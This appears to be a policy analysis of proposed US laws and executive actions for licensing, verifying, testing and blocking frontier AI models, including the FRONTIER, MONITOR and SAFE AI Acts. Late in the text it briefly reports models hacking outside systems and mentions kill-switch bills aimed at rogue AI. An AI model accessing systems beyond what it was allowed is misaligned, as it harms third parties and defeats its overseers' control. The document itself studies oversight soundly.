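The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This standard allows more risk from a more useful model. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and expects the worst plausible accident to cost $1 trillion. If it simply multiplied the cost by the probability, it would accept any chance of that accident below 5%. If the benefits were worth $25 billion, the limit would be 2.5%.

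The bill does not prescribe that calculation, and a verifier could give extra weight to mass deaths. But the verifier would still have to estimate the benefits, and experts in biological weapons or cyberattacks have no special ability to do so. Two competent verifiers could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree on whether its risk is acceptable.

This standard does take one decision away from the developer, because the verifier can find the thresholds the developer writes in its framework too lenient. In the invented case, the verifier would not have to accept the developer's view that biology graduates are not novices.

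### Does the verifier judge the framework or the model?

A licensed verifier would mostly assess a company's framework. It could review the company's governance and written policies through documents and interviews, without testing a model. But it would need to look at particular models to judge whether the company had reduced the risks it had detected, because safeguards that work on one model may fail on the next.

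Other clauses give verifiers reason to test models. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that approved a framework without examining the models would therefore take a considerable risk.

But the bill does not require the IVO to approve each model before release. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, so a developer could release a model in February that no regular report covered until July. The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days after determining that new capabilities had invalidated its earlier findings. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check the results or to follow up on a serious incident.

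The EU Code has almost the opposite gap, since its duty to use outsiders covers tests of the model but not the framework.

### If the verifier says no

Suppose the developer in the invented case is very large, and its IVO finds the framework inadequate on 1 March. The IVO recommends counting biology graduates as novices and adding stronger safeguards before release. It must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold the finding.

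By 15 March the developer has to describe what it has done or intends to do to carry out the recommendations. It replies that it will clarify the definition but will not add the safeguards. The IVO has until 22 March to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and it again says no. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. It releases the model on 1 April.

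The bill does not expressly forbid that release. The developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, failing to reply or misleading the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation.

The bill does not make clear whether a duty to correct exists. It mentions "corrective action obligations" without defining them, and it directs the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Officials might use those words to require developers to carry out recommendations. A developer would probably reply that the rules concern the licensing of IVOs, and that the bill elsewhere accounts for developers that do not make corrections.

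A false promise would be riskier for the developer than an open refusal. If the developer told the Under Secretary that it would add safeguards and then dropped the plan, the IVO would have to report within seven days that the statement was no longer accurate. The developer could also be liable if the statement was a material misrepresentation.

| Finding | What the bill requires next | Who decides the consequence |
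|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds that the developer broke its framework | A redacted report, published within 30 days | The Attorney General may sue for penalties or an injunction, and a court decides |
| The IVO finds the framework or safeguards inadequate | A written reply, a second opinion from the IVO and publication | The developer, unless new rules make correction compulsory |
| The IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | The Secretary |

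### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO, and the Secretary could use it without a referral. The Secretary could act before a model was released, which matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

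The process would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

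A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it as often as necessary, with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone bound by an order who broke it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

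The threshold depends on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk, much as California's law does, as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the disaster might be years away. But a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and expect the harm itself to be close.

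In the invented case, the IVO could use the literal reading to argue that a gap of 25 percentage points reveals a present risk, and refer the model to the Secretary. The developer would answer that success at a harmless exercise does not show that an attack is near. Even after a referral, the Secretary would only have to consider an order. The bill sets no deadline for that decision and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal.

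The same section would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. An injunction against a developer for breaking its framework would probably survive such a suit, because it rests on the broken promise, but the developer could argue that the real reason was fear of an imminent catastrophe.

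Critics said that a different bill, which Anthropic circulated in October 2026, would make it harder for officials to block a model, and the company defended its draft. Whether any such bill has that effect depends on what officials could do without it. A formal procedure with a high threshold would make blocking easier if they had no legal power to do it before, and harder if they could already do it informally.

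### State laws and Trahan's revision

Federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state law, was the most disputed part of both bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June draft's preemption clause would have lasted three years and focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the clause could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

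Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling", according to a report on ArcaMax. The group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed its preemption of state AI laws.

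The July bill would block state laws on a narrower set of subjects, but without the three-year limit. States could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. The Illinois Act's requirement for equivalent federal audits would not protect it, because a state cannot limit what Congress may override.

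This is a difficult trade for someone who wants more outside scrutiny. Developers in all 50 states would face a yearly audit, and the largest would also face verification by an IVO. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce much of the federal law. But states could no longer go further, so New York could not pass its proposal for state-accredited verifiers.

The July bill also omits the June draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident, but that would not cover a company that breaks its framework without causing one.

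Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. The main change, which Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), is that the bill would not override stronger state laws. Illinois could therefore keep its audit if it was stricter than the federal one, and New York could still add its accredited verifiers.

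The revised bill would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. A bad evaluation could therefore still lead the government to block a model. Dropping the broad preemption of state laws may lose Republican votes, since Obernolte had wanted a deal to override those laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another proposal, also uses licensed verifiers but would require approval before release.

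None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### Who pays the verifier?

Under the July bill, the developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it. A verifier that depends on a few rich clients may hesitate to upset them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many top-rated securities later failed.

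The drafters' main answer is the licence, which would require an applicant to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods to the Under Secretary. A licensed IVO would have to disclose its funding, and one of its senior officials would have to certify in every report that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether the market for verifiers was independent and large enough.

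It is hard to see how a firm could be fully independent of an industry that provides most of its income. The bill leaves the details to regulations, and its section on IVOs omits two protections that apply to the yearly compliance audit: a ban on financial interests between the two parties and a ban on payment that depends on the result. The bill also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a critical IVO with a friendlier one. The new IVO would have access to the old reports, which the Under Secretary would already have, but the developer might still get a more lenient assessment.

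But the threat of losing their licence gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. A verifier that misses a serious weakness could lose its whole business, whereas one that reports the weakness and recommends an adequate correction is protected if the developer ignores it. Fathom presents the government's power to revoke licences as a way of holding verifiers to account when their work fails in practice.

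For catastrophic risks, though, practice provides little evidence of whether a verifier is careful, because even a careless one could work for years without a disaster. The Under Secretary would have to find bad work by repeating assessments, which the bill allows but does not require.

Victims of a disaster would have little chance of successfully suing a verifier. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except when wilful misconduct results in death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

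### Would the government be able to supervise them?

Under the July bill, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, the licensing of IVOs and which changes to models and frameworks count as significant, and to set up a system for reporting incidents. The Under Secretary would then have to deal with licence applications, assessment reports and disputes over redactions.

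Yet the bill contains few details about the office. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no staffing level and authorises no specific budget. The fees it charges large developers cover only the cost of registering them. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft.

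Under the bill, private firms would do most of the technical work and expert panels would advise on licences. One endorser, in a Trahan news release reproduced by Capitol Releases, called third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly beyond the executive branch. A private firm can hire faster than a government department and may be able to pay more.

But officials need expertise of their own to license verifiers. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate, including its tests and its method for keeping them up to date. An office with too few specialists might approve weak plans, or take so long to approve good ones that developers had no licensed verifier to hire. Under the July bill's timetable, that delay would also postpone the duty to hire one.

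## What would a government licence or veto change?

A government licence would take the threshold judgement away from the developer, because no model could go on the market until an official had decided its risk was acceptable. A veto would do so only when an official chose to step in. A right to test would leave the judgement with the developer, however bad the results were. Members of Congress proposed bills with features of all three in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. Even the strictest bill appears to give the final judgement to a public official, with outside evaluators supplying only evidence.

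The July version of the FRONTIER Act already contains a narrow veto, the emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk. The proposals below would lower the threshold for a veto, require approval in advance, or have the government run tests without giving it power to act on the results.

### Silence can mean yes or no

A company can go ahead without an answer from the government under a veto, but not under a licence. American drug law uses both. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency tells it to stop. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval and must supply substantial evidence that the drug works. If the agency misses its target date for that decision, the drug stays off the market.

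The same choice arises for AI models:

| | Prior approval (licence) | Veto | Right to test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the threshold judgement | An official, for every model covered | The developer, unless an official intervenes | The developer |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The government must show that the risk justifies a block | Nobody has to prove anything before release |
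| What happens if the government is silent at the deadline | The model stays off the market | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model |

These are the usual rules, and a legislature can change them. If a licensing law treats an application as approved after 60 days without an answer, an official has to act to stop a release, much as under a veto. If a veto law forbids release until the government has finished its review, the government can hold a model back by being slow. A law's rules on deadlines may therefore matter more than whether its sponsors call it a licence.

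A staff shortage also leads a licensing office to approve fewer models, but an office with a veto to block fewer. Developers complain loudly when a licensing office loses half its staff, whereas perhaps nobody notices the same loss at an office with a veto until something goes wrong.

A developer waiting for a licence would have some protection against endless delay. American courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but they normally leave the content of the decision to the agency. The order could also come too late for a product that competitors may overtake within months.

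### The burden of proof in a close case

In the invented case, the evaluator's gap was 25 percentage points and the developer's was 15 without the biology graduates. The threshold was 20, and each gap had a margin of error of about 11 points.

The same trial could keep the model off the market under a licence but fail to do so under a veto, because the burden of proof would shift from the developer to the government. Under a licence, the developer would have to show that the gap was below 20 points. The developer's own figure is compatible with a gap of up to about 26, so an official could refuse approval without accepting the evaluator's definition of a novice. Under a veto, the government would have to show that the gap was above 20. The evaluator's figure is compatible with a gap as low as 14, so a developer could challenge a block even if everyone agreed to count the graduates.

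The burden of proof also determines who has to pay for better evidence. Either side would need a margin of error below 5 points. If the success rates stayed the same, that would require a trial about five times as large, with nearly 1,000 participants instead of 200. Under a licence, the developer would have to recruit them while the model's release was on hold. Under a veto, the government would have to recruit them before the deadline or persuade a court that weaker evidence was enough.

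Legislators can soften this by choosing a lower standard of proof. A law might let an official block a model on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had crossed a threshold, and the evaluator's 25 points could well meet that standard.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They add that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

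A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on IVOs, so private firms would examine the models and officials would decide whether to approve them. Three months earlier, in the essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Schiff argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

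Under this design, the developer no longer makes the threshold judgement but keeps part of the release decision. Approval permits a release but does not require it, so the developer could still hold back a model that the regulator had cleared. It could also decide when to apply and, presumably, which version to submit.

As the applicant, the developer would normally have to show that its model qualifies. The model would stay unreleased while its application went unanswered, unless the law treats silence as consent. An application could be delayed at two stages, first while a verifier finishes its work and then while an official assesses it. California's legislators gave the shortage of qualified assessors as a reason to delay audits until 2030. That shortage would matter much more under licensing, because a developer that needs a licence cannot start selling its model without one, while an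 Illinois developer can keep selling its model if an audit is late.

Approval before release also does not by itself cover models that a company uses only internally. Several of the incidents in the summer of 2026 involved models still in testing, so a regulator who first saw models at release would have seen these ones only after the incidents.

### Federal standards and a block: the SAFE AI Act

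Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. They had published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

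Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills in Congress, ahead of MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, including internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

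The SAFE AI Act would take more control from the developer than a licence alone. A licensing official with no standards of their own might just check a model against the thresholds in the developer's framework. Under the Act, the government would set the threshold, produce much of the evidence and be able to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. The developer would still have a framework, because the sponsors also want to make frameworks mandatory, but a lenient one would no longer protect the company.

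Federal standards would also make the government's case easier to prove. The Secretary might only have to show that a model had failed a specified test, rather than that it was dangerous, which is hard to show before it has hurt anyone. If a standard defined a novice as anyone without a postgraduate degree, the developer in the invented case could no longer exclude people with a bachelor's degree in biology. The government would still have to deal with the margin of error, unless the standard also specified who gets the benefit of the doubt.

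Maloy's explanation of the bill puts more of the burden of proof on developers. She said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. With a power to block, the government usually has to justify its intervention. A law can combine the two by requiring the developer to prove that it met the standards and the Secretary to justify any further restriction.

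The bill also includes an emergency power, which Jacobs described as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would presumably have to show that a model posed such a danger, and a model could fail the federal standard without being dangerous enough for an emergency order.

Government evaluators depend less on the developer than private ones do, because the developer neither chooses them nor pays them. Bank regulators already station examiners inside the largest American banks for similar reasons. Embedded evaluators can see staff discussions and early test results that a visiting firm would miss. But people who spend years inside one developer may come to share its view of the risks, and the developer can offer them better-paid jobs.

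Beyond individual releases, the draft would let CAISI require companies to specify and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would have reason to take an evaluator's warning seriously even if the Secretary did nothing.

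### Eighteen months of waiting

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. Until then, the federal government could stop a model under the Act only by using the emergency power. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

One reason for a delay is that somebody has to write the standards first. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that experts have not agreed how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). Even defining a legal term can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of those incidents.

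Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the tests that already exist. Standards for biological and cyber risks could take effect first, followed by standards for loss of control once the testing methods are ready. But crude early tests could block some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones.

Like MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would not override stronger state laws. Illinois's audits could therefore begin in January 2028 as planned, and would be the main compulsory outside check for several months until the federal system started.

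### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. Two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks described its terms to Reuters in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises their account.

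The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it considered unsafe. A company could challenge the block in federal court.

A duty of care would leave the first judgement with the developer, but officials or a court could later review whether it had taken sensible precautions. A company that had dismissed a credible outside warning without a good reason would be in a weak position. The developer in the invented case would at least have to explain why it excluded biology graduates. However, the duty does not stop a release, and its effect depends on who can enforce it.

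The effect of a veto would depend largely on how closely a court examined the decision. If the court only checked whether the government had acted reasonably, the company would in practice have to prove that it hadn't, but if the court considered all the evidence afresh, the government would have to make its case again. The model would normally stay off the market during the lawsuit unless the court suspended the order, so even a veto that was eventually overturned could delay the model until after a competitor had released its own.

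The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, a narrower set of risks than the other bills cover. Unlike the three main bills, the draft would override state AI laws.

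No text of the bill had appeared by mid-September. A few days earlier, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, possibly this one. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious bills in early December.

Other members of Congress want a veto over models that are already running. In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), but senators said that neither it nor two other AI bills was advancing. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a kill switch bill that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a role, in consultation with the director of national intelligence. The Office of Rep.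 Lieu says the bill is meant to give the government clear authority to shut down rogue AI models.

### Compulsory tests without a power to block

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in 2025, at first resembles a licence. It would forbid developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or publishing its weights, unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Breaking either rule would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

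But the ban depends on whether the developer takes part, not on the test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model even if the department reported serious risks. The developer must hand over its code, training data, weights and other technical material on request. The department attacks the model with methods at least as strong as those it expects real attackers to use, and gives the developer a formal risk report. Where feasible, it also arranges independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations.

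On this reading, a dispute would be about whether the developer had cooperated, and neither side would have to prove that the model was dangerous or safe. If the department had asked for nothing more by the planned release date, the developer could argue that it was complying, although the department might answer that taking part meant waiting for the test to finish.

Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The department would have to start testing within 90 days of enactment and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system that includes standards, certification and licensing requirements. The sponsors therefore wanted to gather evidence first and let Congress decide on a licence later. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has not passed.

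Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in September 2026. The access period is somewhat longer than the 20 business days the EU Code gives as an example of a suitable evaluation period, but it would be very short for a trial with 1,000 people. A fixed period also leaves open what happens when access ends. Unless a law lets such a board refuse or delay a release, its findings can affect the release only by persuading the developer or alarming someone else.

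### OpenAI's proposal to let the deadline pass

The clearest example of a right to test comes from a developer, OpenAI, which published a blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June 2026. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed it two weeks later. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

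Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and a CAISI team needs six weeks to test each one. One team could test about eight of the 20 models, and the other 12 would reach their deadlines without a complete test. Three teams could test all 20 if the submissions were evenly spread, but a backlog would form if several developers released models at once. A developer might also benefit from answering questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited for answers.

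Even after a complete test, the developer would still make the threshold judgement. OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to explain why the remaining risks are appropriately managed. A developer would therefore have to respond to the dangers it had found, but its explanation would not need to satisfy CAISI. In the invented case, even if CAISI agreed with the evaluator about biology graduates, the model would still come out next month.

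OpenAI's blueprint would give the tests some indirect force through yearly independent audits, a link between evaluation and government purchasing, and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. Khan calls liability the backstop that could give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI stated it in a single principle and left the details to legislators.

The blueprint would also override state laws. Khan warns that Congress could do this immediately, whereas CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests. In the meantime, developers could be subject to neither the state laws nor those tests.

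Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework modelled on aviation regulation. It would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. But Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than even the FRONTIER Act. A company's general proposals are not a reliable guide to the legal text it will support.

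### Must the official follow the outside finding?

Congress could treat an outside evaluator's finding in one of three ways in a licensing decision. It could make the finding binding, so that a model that fails the evaluator's test cannot get a licence. It could require the official to consider and answer the finding. Or it could leave the official free to disregard the finding.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides on release | Does the finding bind that decision? |
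|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | An official must approve, then the developer chooses | Apparently not; the official would have to consider it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce blocks it | No; the Secretary may block but does not have to |
| Senate draft | Undecided in September 2026 | The developer, unless the government blocks it | Undecided |
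| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy, with third parties where feasible | The developer, if it has complied with the programme | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer | No |

The official under the MONITOR Act would probably have to consider a verifier's report even if the Act did not expressly require it. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason for its decision. An official who approved a model against the verifier's advice would therefore be wise to explain why in writing.

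That protection works better for developers than for evaluators. A developer refused a licence could go to court, but a verifier whose warning the official disregarded probably could not, because American courts generally hear only people whom a decision has harmed. Members of the public who fear a future catastrophe would have the same difficulty. Courts would therefore scrutinise refusals much more than approvals, which would give a nervous official a reason to approve.

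Making the finding binding would solve this problem, but it would also let a private firm keep a product off the market, and American courts are wary of laws that give government power to private parties. They have been more willing to accept such laws when a public agency supervises the private party and can overrule it. Congress could compromise by letting a verifier's "no" stop a release unless an official publicly overrode it and gave reasons. Or it could write the test into the standards, as the SAFE AI Act might allow, so that a model that failed would violate federal law whatever the Secretary thought of the risk.

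Drug regulation again shows that a licence can exist without a binding outside opinion. In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but the agency approved it the following June. The law gave the decision to officials rather than the manufacturer, and those officials were free to disagree with the independent experts.

The same could happen to the evaluator in the invented case if it were a licensed verifier under the MONITOR Act. It reports a gap of 25 points and recommends stronger safeguards. The official reads the report, decides that biology graduates are not novices, and approves the model. The release is then lawful, and the developer can tell its customers that the government has cleared it. The public may find the evaluator's warning easier to dismiss after the government's approval than it would without a licence,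 when only a company that wanted to sell its product disagreed.

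## Has the US government taken control of releases without a statute?

To some extent it has. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. It then asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI waited until officials reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for AI models. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary and leaves release decisions to each company.

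### From voluntary tests to export controls

Federal involvement in releases began with voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and three more developers followed in May 2026. The agreements can give the government evidence about a model before its release, but they don't give it the power to stop the release.

The government became more assertive after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was very good at hacking. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, which led to a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later,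 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to block all of them, which is probably how an export rule ended public access.

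The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a stark contradiction between the order and what followed. The clause only limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but the department's power over exports normally comes from a law Congress passed in 2018. That law, however, is mainly about what foreigners can obtain and does not set a standard for whether an AI model is safe enough to release in the US.

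### The GPT-5.6 release

On 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had then asked for the limited launch. OpenAI had also told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

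It is unclear what testing informed the request or the approval. A preview of the models' capabilities could mean anything from a briefing on OpenAI's own results to hands-on access for government testers. CAISI may have tested the model under its agreement with the company, but the passages the Center for American Progress quotes from OpenAI and Axios do not mention a test result or a risk threshold. At most eight business days passed between the preview and the approval, while the EU Code gives 20 as an example of an appropriate evaluation period. If officials relied on new tests, they either ran them quickly or started them before the preview.

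OpenAI could almost certainly have legally refused, because a request creates no legal duty, but refusing would have been risky. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could cut off a competitor's models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company demanded safeguards on military use. OpenAI had its own defence contract to protect.

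The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but the think tank itself describes the threat as implicit. OpenAI may also have found the request sensible, or thought good relations with the government were worth a short delay.

Altman's account suggests that the government at first acted as if it had a veto, since OpenAI would have launched openly if officials had not objected. Once OpenAI had agreed to the preview, it waited for their approval to launch openly, as it would under a licence. Either way, officials changed a release decision that the company had already made.

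### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The voluntary framework was ready in early August. On 4 August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss how the government would review frontier models before launch. There was no plan to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework.

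Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting was supposed to end confusion about the rules, but smaller AI labs were unhappy with the result. A developer or outside evaluator that has not seen the framework cannot tell what evidence would satisfy the reviewers. The evaluator in the invented case could report a gap of 25 percentage points without knowing whether officials would consider it important.

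### The September accord

In September the administration publicly backed self-regulation. On the 29th, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which presumably explains CAISI's new name. The six companies include Meta, which had not signed the EU Code, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had.

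Trump published the accord, which is one page of text and a page of signatures, on the social network Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
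2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

None of these layers sets a risk threshold or makes a release depend on anyone's approval. The third layer mostly describes an audit, although the auditor might need to test models to check whether the controls detect dangerous abilities. Even if an auditor concluded that a company's monitoring works perfectly and has correctly measured a dangerous ability, the company could still release the model.

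In the invented case, the auditor might report that the controls are weak because the framework does not define "novices". The board committee would then have to make sure the company fixed the problem. But the company could do so by adopting its own definition, which excludes biology graduates, and then release the model as planned.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish at least a redacted copy of their audit reports, so the public may learn more from that law than from the accord.

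A board committee has some real power, because directors can usually replace a chief executive who ignores them. It could also hear about problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from an auditor might have learned of those warnings in time. But its members are still directors, with a duty to look after the company's interests.

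### How the signatories describe it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that frontier models are so complex that they are very hard to "get into", and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

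Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were more cautious, and both called the accord a start. The signatories also accept in its text that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

Outside opinion is divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball reports, however, that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

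### The deadlines agreed in December

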